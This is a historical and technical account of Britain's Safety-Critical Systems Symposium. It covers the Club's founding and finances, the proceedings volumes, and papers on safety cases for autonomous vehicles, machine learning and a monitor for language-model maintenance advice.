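# The Safety-Critical Systems Symposium and its proceedings

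## How the symposium began and how it ran until 2012

The Safety-Critical Systems Symposium is a three-day conference on the safety of engineered systems, especially those that rely on computers. It has taken place in Britain every February since 1993, and each meeting has its own volume of proceedings. The organiser is the Safety-Critical Systems Club ("the Club"), a not-for-profit professional network of engineers, managers, regulators, academics and tool suppliers. Each meeting is usually called SSS plus the year, so SSS'12 is the symposium of February 2012.

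### Safety-critical systems, assurance and the safety case

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do other serious harm. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's examples are air traffic control, railway signalling, automatic braking in cars, nuclear power stations and medical equipment. The danger can also come from work done far from the machinery. In *Planes and Computers*, Stan Price (2022) recalled that around 1968 he was responsible for the programs behind the operating manuals of two British aircraft, the Nimrod and the 748. One program calculated engine performance, a second used the result to calculate how the aircraft would perform, and a third sorted the output into tables. Pilots used the tables to look up, for instance, the shortest runway they could use at a given weight, altitude and temperature. When two aircraft slid off the same runway in one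 afternoon, Price's programs were suspected, but the error was in a correction for landing on wet grass that somebody had worked out by hand.

Assurance means giving people justified confidence that a system is safe enough, along with the evidence for that confidence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For Price's manuals, a safety case might start from the claim that a crew who follow the tables can always stop on the runway. That claim holds only if the engine program, the performance program and the corrections for wet surfaces are right, and the printed table matches the output. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence, such as test flights or an independent recalculation. Setting out the argument this way should expose a correction supported only by one person's arithmetic, though people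 can write safety cases carelessly.

Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which diagrams a safety case as goals, strategies and evidence. Its users issued a first community standard in November 2011, according to the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *citation index*.

Under one common British test, a system is acceptably safe if its developers have reduced the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and a cost-benefit analysis can support the claim that they have done so. John McDermid is a professor of software engineering at the University of York and a regular author at the symposium. In *Safe, Ethical & Sustainable* (2022), he thinks this use of benefits is too narrow because it leaves out what society gains from having the system.

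### From a software reliability club to a safety club

In the early 1980s a group of people in industry and universities who were worried about how often software failed took the name Centre for Software Reliability. Bev Littlewood at City University in London and Tom Anderson at Newcastle University then set up research centres under the same name. City worked on measuring reliability and Newcastle on achieving it. Their Software Reliability and Metrics Club, the predecessor of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, first met in London in October 1984, with more than 100 delegates, and went on to run 68 events before it closed in 2005. This history comes from *View From The Desk* (Anderson and Atkinson, 2022), a cheerful memoir in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's newsletter by Anderson and Joan Atkinson, who between them managed that club from 1991 to 2016.

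By the late 1980s programmable electronics were moving into every sector, and the government asked for proposals on how to limit the added risk. The Club became one part of a research programme with £12 million available, £9 million from the Department of Trade and Industry and £3 million from the Science and Engineering Research Council (SERC), according to "Contemporary Systems and Cybernetics", a 1991 notice in the journal *Kybernetes*. The Centre for Software Reliability had proposed an upgraded version of its existing club, aimed at safety. The proposal was written in a rush before the deadline, with Atkinson faxing long sections by Robin Bloomfield to Anderson's hotel in the United States.

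The bid won after a competitive presentation. The 1991 contract formally went to the British Computer Society, acting for itself and the Institution of Electrical Engineers, but Anderson and Atkinson write that the Centre was to receive all the funding and do all the work. Public funding tapered off over three years, during which the Club had to meet set targets and become self-supporting, as it has been since 1994.

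The sources disagree about who shared the cost with the Department. Anderson and Atkinson name the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), as does one of the Club's web pages, but another names SERC. SERC is correct, because EPSRC did not exist in 1991. The science minister told Parliament in February 1994 that EPSRC would come into existence on 1 April that year (Hansard, *HC Deb 02 February 1994 vol 236 c790W*, 1994). *Our history*, by UKRI, which now oversees the research councils, dates SERC from 1981 to 1994, and the *Kybernetes* notice named SERC at the time. The mistake is easy to make, because EPSRC came out of the break-up of SERC, almost 28 years before the founders wrote their memoir.

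The Club first met in July 1991, as part of a Department of Trade and Industry conference in Manchester. The organisers had planned on a small room, but 256 people came and the meeting had to move to the main auditorium. As of early 2022, that was still the largest attendance at any Club event. So many people may have come partly because engineers had so little guidance. Paul Hampton, the newsletter's editor, pointed out in 2022 that IEC 61508, now the general international standard for the safety of programmable electronic systems, did not exist when the Club began.

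### The first meeting and the early format

The first symposium ran from 9 to 11 February 1993 at the Watershed Media Centre in Bristol. Its proceedings, *Directions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Redmill and Anderson, 1993), presented it as a forum on making computer systems safe enough for safety-critical uses in industry. Felix Redmill, the Club's first Coordinator, put together its programmes and newsletters. Tuesday's papers described experience from around Europe, including certification in Germany, the European Space Agency's safety programmes, and the Swedish State Railways' use of "n-version" software, for which separate teams write the same program independently so that one team's mistake should not bring down the whole system. Another paper gave a sociologist's view of why safety-critical computing projects are hard to manage. Wednesday's papers covered current research, and one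 of them dealt with data in hospital laboratories.

Anderson and Atkinson describe the early format as one tutorial day followed by two days of invited talks, with delegates free to book either part or both. The 1993 symposium differed slightly, with papers beginning on the opening Tuesday, but the format had become routine by 2008, and the preface to that year's proceedings, *Improvements in System Safety* (Redmill and Anderson, 2008), describes the same arrangement. The 2008 tutorial was about the safety case, and an accompanying paper opened the volume.

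The organisers chose and invited the speakers, so the old programmes show what Redmill and his colleagues thought the field should hear about. Working engineers may have offered different topics if asked.

Nancy Leveson, an American authority on system safety, gave the tutorial in 2009, in the week that heavy snow shut down much of the transport around Brighton. She landed at Heathrow on the Monday, took whichever trains got her nearer to the coast, and reached the hotel at about eleven at night. Only about five delegates failed to turn up. The tutorial day lasted until 2011. In 2012 the Club devoted all three days to papers, and a year later it began choosing most of them from submitted abstracts.

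### What kept the Club solvent

Anderson and Atkinson write that the Club could predict its costs but not its income. One-day seminars barely covered their costs. Membership was a steadier source of income, but not a growing one. The database held about 2,500 people in January 1995, whereas by 2015 there were a little over 700 members in company packages and about 750 individuals outside them. The packages gave employers a group discount, which reduced the Club's revenue per head, and in return the Club could renegotiate each package every year.

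The symposium was the Club's biggest event and ran for three days, so the fees more than covered the costs. The exhibition brought in more money. Companies that sold safety tools and services took stands at the symposium, where most of the people walking past were potential customers. To thank the exhibitors and draw people to their stands, the Club supplied carefully chosen malt whiskies, and in later years beers and then ciders.

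Even so, a badly judged booking could wipe out the margin. Hotels charged for each delegate each day but insisted on a guaranteed minimum, so overestimating attendance could mean paying for unused places. Redmill, Atkinson and Anderson each estimated the attendance and used the average. They deliberately booked barely enough bedrooms, and occasionally asked a friendly delegate to sleep elsewhere. Once, when a trade fair in Birmingham had filled the Belfry hotel, a dozen people had to move, and the Club provided transport and paid their bar bills.

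The best-attended symposium that the founders record is SSS'01, with 213 people. It too ran out of beds, and a party from the Royal Air Force agreed to move to another hotel. The only other Club event of similar size was a two-day meeting on standards in Cambridge in 1992, which drew 205. Up to summer 2016 the Club held 127 events (86 seminars, 17 tutorials and 24 symposia) with an average attendance of 78, which implies roughly 9,900 attendances in total. The average is a poor guide to attendance at a typical symposium because most of the events were one-day seminars.

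### The volumes and the venues

Springer-Verlag published Redmill and Anderson's first volume and remained the publisher for twenty years. Redmill and Anderson edited the series until 2008. Chris Dale, one of Redmill's successors as Coordinator, then joined Anderson to edit the volumes of 2009 to 2012, according to *Safety-critical Systems Symposium (SSS)* on dblp, an online bibliography of computer science. The Safety-Critical Systems Club started to publish the proceedings itself around 2013, according to its *List of Papers and Articles published via the SCSC*.

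The table covers every edition up to the one the Safety-Critical Systems Club has announced for 9 to 11 February 2027. The Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek's *Safety Critical Systems Club*, a German library listing, fills some gaps in dblp's list of early volumes. A blank cell means no source confirms the entry.

| Year | City | Title of the volume | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Bristol | Directions in Safety-Critical Systems | Springer |
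| 1994 | Birmingham | Technology and Assessment of Safety-Critical Systems | Springer |
| 1995 | | | Springer |
| 1996 | Leeds | Safety-Critical Systems: The Convergence of High Tech and Human Factors | Springer |
| 1997 | Brighton | Safer Systems | Springer |
| 1998 | Birmingham | Industrial Perspectives of Safety-critical Systems | Springer |
| 1999 | Huntingdon | Towards System Safety | Springer |
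| 2000 | Southampton | Lessons in System Safety | Springer |
| 2001 | Bristol | | Springer |
| 2002 | Southampton | Components of System Safety | Springer |
| 2003 | | | Springer |
| 2004 | | | Springer |
| 2005 | Southampton | Constituents of Modern System-safety Thinking | Springer |
| 2006 | Bristol | Developments in Risk-based Approaches to Safety | Springer |
| 2007 | Bristol | The Safety of Systems | Springer |
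| 2008 | | Improvements in System Safety | Springer |
| 2009 | Brighton | Safety-Critical Systems: Problems, Process and Practice | Springer |
| 2010 | Bristol | Making Systems Safer | Springer |
| 2011 | Southampton | Advances in Systems Safety | Springer |
| 2012 | Bristol | Achieving Systems Safety | Springer |
| 2013 | Bristol | | The Club |
| 2014 | | | The Club |
| 2015 | | | The Club |
| 2016 | | | The Club |
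| 2017 | Bristol | | The Club |
| 2018 | | Evolution of System Safety | The Club |
| 2019 | Bristol | Engineering Safe Autonomy | The Club |
| 2020 | | Assuring Safe Autonomy | The Club |
| 2021 | | Systems and Covid-19 | The Club |
| 2022 | Bristol and online | Safer Systems: The Next 30 Years | The Club |
| 2023 | | The Future of Safe Systems | The Club |
| 2024 | | Safe AI Systems | The Club |
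| 2025 | York | Developing Safer Complex Systems | The Club |
| 2026 | York | AI and Safety Critical Systems | The Club |
| 2027 | | | |

(For 2008 dblp has Brighton, but that year's programme does not bear it out.)

Sixteen of the twenty meetings up to 2012 have a confirmed location. Six were in Bristol, four in Southampton, two each in Brighton and Birmingham, and one each in Leeds and Huntingdon. The Birmingham-area hotel was the Belfry.

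Bristol remained a regular venue afterwards. The 2013 symposium was announced for the Marriott Royal Hotel there (Safety-Critical Systems Club, *21st Safety-critical Systems Symposium*), and the University of York ran a workshop in the same hotel on the eve of SSS'19 (University of York, *Workshop on autonomy and AI Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2019*). *Safety critical systems* (Bell, 2017), a history of the field's standards, was a paper for the 2017 meeting in Bristol. The other regular city is now York, the host in 2025 and 2026. The University of York took over the running of the Club from Newcastle in August 2016. Since December 2020 the Club has been an independent community interest company, a type of British company that exists to benefit a community rather than private shareholders.

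### What people talked about before machine learning

The last Springer volume contains twenty papers, and its contents list in dblp's *20th SSS 2012* gives a fair idea of what the meeting then covered. The first paper, by the British software engineer Martyn Thomas, is about accidental systems and hidden assumptions. Several authors wrote about standards and the levels within them. Stuart Reid introduced a new standard for software testing. McDermid and Andrew Rae weighed up goal-based standards, which set out what a system must achieve and leave the method to the developer. Odd Nordland played devil's advocate on "SIL 4", the most demanding of the four safety integrity levels, which grade how dependable a safety function has to be.

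Accidents were another regular topic. Peter Ladkin wrote about the Fukushima nuclear disaster, which had happened eleven months earlier, and Graham Braithwaite asked whether investigators ever reach the systemic causes of accidents. Two papers covered railways and one covered electromagnetic interference. Chris Johnson discussed cyber-security, and Allan Bain asked whether anyone really understands safety culture.

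Earlier meetings had a similar mix, judging by the Club's incomplete index for those years. In 2005 Michael Prince explained risk matrices, the grids that rank a hazard by likelihood and severity. The 2006 programme included a risk assessment of traffic management on the M42 motorway and Redmill's paper on the risks that management itself poses. By 2009 the topics also included electronic health records.

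None of the twenty titles of 2012 mentions artificial intelligence, machine learning or neural networks. Sirma Celik's paper on safety processes for unmanned aircraft comes closest to autonomy, a system's ability to decide and act without a person directing each step. Chris Hobbs and Martin Lloyd used a technique with roots in AI research, the Bayesian belief network, which links uncertain statements so that evidence for one changes the probability of the others. But they used it to help prepare an assurance case, and the system being assessed did not have to contain any AI. Titles are a crude measure, and Roger Rivett's paper on technological change in the car industry could have covered topics its title doesn't mention. Still, most of the methods presented assumed that somebody had written down what the software should do and that somebody else could check the code against it. Those methods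 could suit an unmanned aircraft well enough if it flew by written rules.

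## New ways of choosing and publishing papers, and the first work on autonomy, 2013 to 2022

Until 2012 the organisers invited the speakers. For SSS'13 they chose most of the talks from submitted abstracts, which Anderson and Atkinson consider a bigger change than the switch to three days of papers a year earlier. Because engineers could propose their own topics, the later programmes are better evidence of what people in the field were working on. They are still not a neutral sample, because the abstracts were selected and the programmes still included keynotes. SSS'20 had six keynotes alongside the submitted talks and the working groups' updates, according to the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety-Critical Systems Symposium (SSS'20)* (2020).

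### Publishing without Springer

The Club took over publication of the proceedings from Springer at about the same time. It put the papers on its website as PDFs, and for SSS'20 it added the slides and some videos. But the papers became harder to find. Academic search services had routinely indexed the Springer volumes, whereas dblp's list of the series stops at 2012, just before autonomous systems became a regular topic at the symposium.

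The Safety-Critical Systems Club now has its own citation index, which gives each paper a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers use. Some volumes are also in library catalogues. The German research organisation Fraunhofer has a record of *Engineering Safe Autonomy* (2019), the SSS'19 volume, with an ISBN and the Club as publisher. Other records are poor. The University of York's repository lists the proceedings as "UNSPECIFIED" in its entry for *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety* (Alexander, Ashmore and Banks, 2018), although the first author works at York.

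In January 2022 the Club launched a journal, the *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal*, with online issues planned for each January and July and a printed volume each December. The Club advertised it in its newsletter as a peer-reviewed mixture of industrial papers and academic research. In peer review, other specialists read the whole paper and can ask for corrections before it is published. The symposium's organisers choose talks from abstracts, which is a weaker check on a paper's reasoning but lets engineers report on unfinished projects. The Club may also have reviewed full papers for the proceedings, since the advertisement called the journal its "latest peer-reviewed publication".

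### York, independence and the pandemic

Anderson and Atkinson handed the Club over in August 2016 to Tim Kelly, who worked with Alex King at the University of York. Mike Parsons, the Coordinator since 2014, stayed on, and he and Kelly edited the volumes for 2018 and 2019. Kelly had been writing about safety cases for the symposium since at least 2006. McDermid directed a large research programme at York on the safety of autonomous systems. Several of the papers below have York authors, so the growth of autonomy as a topic at the symposium may partly reflect who was running the Club.

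The Club left the university's management in December 2020, when it became a community interest company. The following May, Parsons titled his newsletter article about the Club "The SCSC is its Own Boss!" By the end of 2021 the Club had held 157 public events, 30 of them since the summer of 2016.

SSS'20 took place at the Principal Hotel in York from 11 to 13 February 2020, a few weeks before Britain's first lockdown. The Club held SSS'21 entirely online. In its volume, *Systems and Covid-19* (Nicholson and Parsons, 2021), Peter Ladkin wrote about the chance of infection in day care for very young children, and Simon Whiteley applied a method of accident analysis to the British government's response. The volume also covers other subjects, including wireless links and satellite launches. People could attend SSS'22 either in Bristol or online.

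### Autonomy enters the programme

A few papers on autonomy had appeared before the move to York. One in 2015 was on checking the behaviour of swarms, and the SSS'16 papers included some on assessing the risks of an autonomous car and on insuring one. The engineering magazine EEJournal reported from SSS'17 that systems built with machine learning were leaving the laboratory and that it was "not at all clear" how anyone could evaluate their safety. The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, offered little help. Its second edition, then in final draft, did not mention autonomous vehicles.

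The Club had by then set up a Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG), and Alexander and colleagues presented the group's approach at SSS'18. Their example was an imaginary hospital system in which a neural network, software that learns patterns from examples, analyses a scan and gives one of three results: take another image, start a treatment with unpleasant side effects, or give the patient the all-clear. The network stops learning before it goes into use, so the same image always produces the same result. The system has no safe default, unlike railway signalling, which can often fail safely by stopping the trains. A wrong all-clear delays treatment, a wrong diagnosis leads to needless treatment, and even an unnecessary second scan worries the patient and wastes resources.

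Alexander and colleagues sorted the problems by how close engineers were to solving them. One of the closest to being solved was checking that the scans in daily use still resembled those the developers had used for training and testing. The hospital might buy a new scanner that produces slightly different images, the disease might become more common, or the relationship between the image and the correct diagnosis might change. Statisticians already had ways to detect all of these shifts, but nobody had settled how to apply them adequately when patients' safety was at stake.

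Other problems needed research. An independent team should test the network on data that the developers have not used, but nobody knew how much independence was enough. There was also no agreed list of typical errors for testers to look for. One known error is the adversarial example, in which a small, carefully chosen change to an image makes the network give a completely different answer. The authors doubted that statistical testing could ever give enough confidence in a vehicle full of passengers, and they wanted methods for analysing the network itself.

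A few problems looked as though they might have no solution. A system that keeps learning in service may learn something dangerous after testing ends. Self-driving cars from rival manufacturers might each be safe alone but interact dangerously, much as simple trading programs have interacted to cause sudden market crashes.

Alexander and colleagues were bluntest about supposed shortcuts. They argued that explaining a single decision is useful after an accident, but nobody can read enough explanations to judge the whole system. Driving tests work for people because an examiner can rely on how people apply what they have learned to new situations, but neural networks do this differently. Calling a system "advisory" helps only if the person taking the advice can check it independently and will not be blamed for ignoring it.

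The SSS'18 paper is best read as the starting plan of the SASWG, a group of volunteers from industry, government agencies and universities that went on to write guidance. The group published a small first set of objectives, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, in February 2019, and had reached a fourth version by February 2024.

### How many miles would be enough?

Alexander and colleagues also rejected the idea that driving enough miles could prove autonomous cars safe. A year later, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), of Carnegie Mellon University and the company Edge Case Research, gave figures to support this objection in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*. Their paper collects the mistakes they had seen in safety cases, mainly for self-driving vehicles.

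One mistake was to run a fleet on public roads for a while and then declare it safe. Koopman posted the relevant extract online as *The Insufficient Testing Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019). In 2016 there were 1.18 deaths for every 100 million vehicle miles in the United States, or about one per 85 million miles. Suppose that an autonomous car causes deaths at a steady rate of r per mile, and that each is independent of the others. The chance of covering n miles without a death is then

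e^(−rn)

To be 95% confident that the true death rate is below r per mile, testers need the chance of no deaths in n miles at rate r to be no more than 5%. This requires rn to be at least about 3, so n miles without a death support a rate below about 3/n. For a rate of one death per 85 million miles, testers need 255 million miles without a death. If one person dies during the test, the requirement rises to 403 million miles, and after a second death it rises to 535 million.

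Smaller tests support much weaker claims. A company whose cars had driven ten million miles without a death could claim, at 95% confidence, only that they cause fewer than 30 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit about 25 times the American average. The cars might be far safer, but the company could not show this from the mileage alone.

Even 255 million miles would be enough only if failures were random and independent, and the cars and roads stayed the same. In the extracts that Koopman posted with *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019), he and his co-authors doubted all these assumptions. Every car in a fleet has the same software defects. Many of the cars will meet strangely dressed pedestrians on Halloween, and a blizzard will affect every car in the area at once.

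Developers also change the software as they go, fixing whatever goes wrong and then driving again. A fix can introduce a new fault, so if test driving is the only evidence, the count of miles has to go back to zero each time. The fixes may also achieve very little if there are many remaining faults and each is rare. If a car had 10,000 faults, each causing a failure once in a billion miles, together they would cause one failure every 100,000 miles. Ten million miles of testing would reveal about a hundred of them, and fixing all hundred would cut the failure rate by just 1%.

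Simulated miles cost less than road miles, but someone still has to decide which situations to simulate. If developers rerun the same tests until the car passes, they know only that it is free of the faults those tests can find. Records of human accidents have gaps too, because people avoid some dangers without thinking. If drivers habitually slow down on tight bends, their accident records may never show that an emergency braking system works badly there, but an autonomous car that takes the bend faster would expose the fault.

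Koopman and colleagues suggested that testing could still be useful if a developer watched closely for odd situations and near misses, and responded before a similar situation killed someone. The safety case would then have to show that the developer would do this quickly enough, which is difficult if a whole fleet meets the same problem on one day.

People kept making the mileage argument. In December 2025 a contributor to a system safety mailing list complained, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that companies still claimed great safety on far too little evidence. The contributor and colleagues had worked out how to combine test miles with the confidence developers can justify before the first drive, and had looked at how to allow for later changes to the car. Alexander and colleagues' earlier view that any change invalidates all mileage evidence now looks too strict, but the contributor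 still found strong claims hard to prove.

### A safety argument for machine learning

If miles alone can't support the claim, much of the evidence has to come from how developers built the system. The British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) paid a group led by the consultancy Frazer-Nash to work out what a safety argument for machine learning might look like. *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning* (Allsopp, Smith and colleagues, 2019) presented the interim work at SSS'19. The paper was deliberately general, and considered which arguments people can and cannot make about systems whose behaviour is not fully predictable.

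Three members of the project gave a short paper with the same title at a naval technology conference that May. McCloskey, Allsopp and Carter (2019) built the argument on five principles of software safety, usually called "four plus one", all of which machine learning made harder to follow. The University of York had set aside an hour for the same principles at its workshop before SSS'19.

| Principle | Difficulty with machine learning in 2019 |
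|---|---|
| Write safety requirements that cover the software's part in each hazard | Developers may be unable to list every situation the system will meet |
| Carry the intent of the requirements into the design | Developers proceed by trial and error, and their choices depend on one another |
| Show that the software meets the requirements | People cannot easily interpret what the software has learned, and no set of tests covers every input |
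| Find and reduce hazardous behaviour | Weaknesses can come from the data, the learning algorithm or the way developers measure success |
| Match the level of confidence to the risk | The field had no agreed levels of rigour like those for ordinary software |

In the slides for the talk, McCloskey and colleagues compared the accuracy of AI systems with the failure rates that safety engineers expect. A network with 99% accuracy is wrong once in a hundred times, whereas a high-integrity system may have to fail less than once in 100,000 hours, and sometimes less than once in a billion. They put the gap at a factor of at least 1,000. The comparison is loose because the first figure is per decision and the second is per hour. A camera system that classifies ten images a second with 99% accuracy makes 360 mistakes an hour. How many are dangerous depends on how the rest of the system handles them.

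Accuracy can also be high in a system that doesn't work. If ten people out of 1,000 are allowed into a building, a system that turns everybody away is 99% accurate (the slides say 99.9%, apparently a slip). Testing every possible input is impractical, because the number of possible colour images measuring 512 by 512 pixels has about 1.9 million digits. McCloskey and colleagues suggested covering the kinds of thing that can vary, such as the weather, the lighting or dirt on the sensor, but admitted that covering even one category exhaustively would be hard.

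They kept the task manageable by assuming a single machine that had stopped learning before it went into use. This left out two of the problems that Alexander and colleagues had thought might be insoluble, learning in service and interaction between different makers' machines. They suggested, among other things, using conventional software to keep the machine learning component within safe limits. Alexander and colleagues had also considered such a monitor, and warned that it could be difficult to give strong guarantees and still leave the system enough freedom to be useful.

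The next step was to find evidence for the argument. At SSS'20, Allsopp, McCloskey and colleagues (2020) presented *Generating the Evidence Necessary to Support Machine Learning Safety Claims*. They modelled how developers produce machine-learned software, including what they make at each stage and how they get from one product to the next. They then used the model to search systematically for places where a hazardous error could enter. In the hospital example, a clerk might attach the wrong diagnosis to an old scan long before anybody trains a network on it. Allsopp and colleagues proposed controls to prevent or catch such errors and discussed whether developers could realistically apply them.

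This was a sensible way to organise the work, but it was still mostly a plan. In May 2019 the group was looking for real autonomy projects on which to demonstrate its approach.

### Is the safety case itself good enough?

These authors all assumed that the evidence belonged in a safety case. But Koopman and colleagues had seen the same faults in numerous safety cases, and Chris Hobbs had written for SSS'16 about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A team that has to argue that its own product is safe is obviously at risk of this bias. At SSS'21, two sets of authors wrote about the safety case itself.

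Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0: A Manifesto* (2021) responded to the complaint that assurance is slow, expensive and holds back innovation. They proposed making it more rigorous. They wanted a safety case to explain why each piece of evidence supports its claim, and to record "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false or the argument for it unsound. For Stan Price's aircraft manuals, one defeater would be that somebody had miscalculated the correction for wet grass. The team would have to answer it, perhaps with an independent recalculation, or weaken the claim.

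More rigour can save time when a product changes, because the team can see which claims depended on the changed part and does not have to start again. Alexander and colleagues had pointed out that a total of accident-free miles does not help in this way, because nobody can relate it to particular parts of the design.

Rushby's strict standard for a finished argument is that the team should have considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change its judgement. That may be achievable for a runway table, but it is hard to see how anyone could meet it for a car on open roads. Koopman and colleagues doubted that developers of such cars could ever show they had found all the rare situations that matter. A developer might do better with a narrower claim, such as one about a vehicle that never leaves a warehouse.

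The other paper was *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), by Ibrahim Habli, Rob Alexander and Richard Hawkins of York. The question carried some weight because researchers at York had worked on safety cases for years. They had not given up on safety cases, though. In the same month, Habli and Hawkins published a method called AMLAS with Paterson and other colleagues (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021). It provides reusable patterns for the safety case of a machine learning component and a process for producing the evidence as developers build the component. In 2025, the Safety-Critical Systems Club published a paper by Hawkins, Jane Fenn and Mark Nicholson on how to create clear operational safety cases.

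No later title in the Club's index is a direct reply to either paper, but others were already thinking along similar lines to Bloomfield and Rushby. Paul Chinneck and Yvonne Oakshott wrote for the same meeting about "dialectic" argument in assurance cases, which allows for objections. Bloomfield and other colleagues also included generic templates for defeaters in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a 135-page report for Dstl dated 26 February 2021. It has further templates for hazard analysis, a sensor that uses machine learning, a safety monitor and changes to a system over time.

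A team starting a safety case for machine learning in 2021 therefore had detailed methods to follow, which Alexander and colleagues had lacked three years earlier. But most of this work assumed that the developers had trained a component for a defined task and could examine the training data. Large language models, which became a topic at the symposium soon afterwards, fit that assumption badly because a company that builds one into a safety-critical product has usually bought it and may never see the training data.

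## AI becomes a main theme, 2023 to 2025

Autonomy was a regular topic by SSS'23, whose volume is titled *The Future of Safe Systems*. One team applied STPA, Nancy Leveson's hazard analysis method, to two industrial robots, and another wrote about designing safer autonomous aircraft. The meeting opened only ten weeks after ChatGPT's public release, and no title in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's incomplete index for that year mentions AI or language models.

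A year later, the proceedings were titled *Safe AI Systems*. In that volume, Parsons (2024) expected AI to change how engineers work as well as what they build, and thought it might eventually write safety cases. SSS'24 took place in Bristol from 13 to 15 February 2024, and the Safety and Reliability Society's notice, *Safety Critical Systems Symposium SSS'24*, listed "Safety of AI" among the themes. On the second day, delegates questioned a panel of experts about AI, according to the February issue of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety Systems* (2025).

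### Checking what a language model writes

The buyer of a language model can check what it writes even without the training data. Researchers at the University of Hull proposed doing this for offshore wind turbine maintenance. Walker, Aslansefat and colleagues (2024) report in *SafeLLM*, a later version of their SSS'24 paper, that the Teesside wind farm has had up to 500 alarms in a day, or about one every three minutes. Many are false or trivial. The researchers want a language model to read a series of alarms and recommend a repair, but the model might invent a procedure or recommend something dangerous.

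To catch dangerous advice, a second program turns each recommended sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A monitor compares this vector with those of known unsafe sentences and alerts the maintenance manager if it finds a close match. If the advice really was unsafe, it joins the list. Walker and colleagues tried two measures of closeness. The usual one is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between vectors A and B:

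cos θ = A·B / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The other is the Wasserstein or "earth mover's" distance, which treats two sets of numbers as heaps of earth and measures the work needed to turn one heap into the other. If P and Q are the cumulative distributions of the two sets, it is the area between them:

W = ∫ |P(x) − Q(x)| dx

To catch invented procedures, the monitor would send the model the same question several times and flag any answer that differed too much from the rest. In the researchers' example, nine of ten answers agreed and the tenth was fabricated. The monitor would not flag a wrong answer that the model gave every time.

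Real maintenance records were of little use for testing, because they contain entries such as "Work in A4". The researchers instead had ChatGPT write ten safe and ten unsafe sentences in each of ten categories. One unsafe sentence claimed that nobody needed fall protection near the gearbox. Cosine similarity agreed with ChatGPT's labels 78% of the time on average, and the earth mover's distance 67.5%. Guessing would have scored about 50%. The researchers had proposed the earth mover's distance as the improvement, yet the older measure did better in seven categories. (The published percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which is impossible with twenty sentences, so there may have been forty in each category.)

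The earth mover's distance did slightly better in a second analysis, which covered every possible cut-off between safe and unsafe. It averaged 0.78, against 0.725 for the other measure, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The accuracy figures make both measures look better than they are, because the researchers tried many cut-offs on the same sentences and reported the best one for each category.

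If the researchers applied the formula to the raw numbers in each vector, they also lost the order of the numbers and probably much of the meaning. Comparing sentences is risky anyway, because opposite instructions can share nearly all their words, as in "isolate the power before opening the panel" and "open the panel before isolating the power". Walker and colleagues called the results preliminary and were working with the energy company EDF on better data. They had not yet tested the monitor on repair advice from a model trained for the job, so a wind farm could not have relied on it to stop a dangerous instruction.

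### A safety case for a car that keeps changing

Koopman and colleagues had wanted developers to watch closely for near misses, because test miles alone could not prove an autonomous car safe. At SSS'24, Wagner and Carlan (2024) of Edge Case Research presented *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, which made this monitoring part of the safety case. The framework is a reusable argument, drawn in GSN, for developers who want to comply with UL 4600, a 2020 standard for the safety of autonomous products.

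The argument starts from the claim that the car's automated driver is safe enough for the conditions in which it will operate. Three claims support it:

- **Live It Right:** the companies that build and run the car have a sound safety culture. They must not, for example, launch a poor version on the promise of fixing it later.
- **Engineer It Right:** the developers have looked for hazards systematically and dealt with them by recognised methods.
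- **Operate It Right:** restrictions on use, such as keeping away from schools, are in force, and failures on the road are no more frequent than the developers assumed.

The fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine to cause an accident, connects the second and third claims. If developers expect the car to fail to detect one pedestrian in 10,000, and the emergency brake to miss one in 100 of those, they can calculate that the car will fail to brake for one pedestrian in a million. This assumes that the two failures are independent, which they are not if the same blizzard stops both systems from detecting pedestrians. Once the cars are in service, the company's records may show that they are missing one pedestrian in 1,000. The risk is then ten times the estimate, and the company can take the fleet off the road, possibly before anybody is hurt.

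Wagner and Carlan call such measurements safety performance indicators. A "leading" indicator, such as how often the car overlooks pedestrians, gives early warning, while a "lagging" one counts crashes and other harm. Each indicator is tied to a claim in the safety case and shows when that claim may be false. The safety case is also "live", meaning that it links to the latest test results and that software identifies the claims affected by a change to the car.

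This does not solve the mileage problem. Wagner and Carlan accept that confidence will be low at launch, and ask regulators to rely on good engineering, a sound safety culture and close monitoring until there is more data. That seems reasonable for a few cars on quiet routes, but much less so for a large fleet. Wagner and Carlan also admit that choosing indicators and automating the checks are slow, and that their framework did not yet cover cyber-security.

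The published framework gives the top nine levels of the argument but no trial results. Two years later, *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) reported a method for assessing safety cases that uses the framework as a reference. Wagner had applied the method to cases from several developers. The framework is therefore useful to assessors, but this does not show whether it makes cars safer.

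### A robot in a nuclear glovebox

The third paper tested York's guidance on Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), which covers the whole autonomous system and its surroundings, whereas AMLAS covers only the machine learning component. Mulvana, Marsland and Boden (2024) and three co-authors applied SACE to the first design of a robotic glovebox with AI. A glovebox is a sealed container with built-in gloves, through which technicians handle radioactive material. According to the abstract, a robot could relieve a shortage of skilled operators and allow the work to continue without breaks. The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA, 2024) described the result as a first-of-a-kind safety case for an autonomous glovebox.

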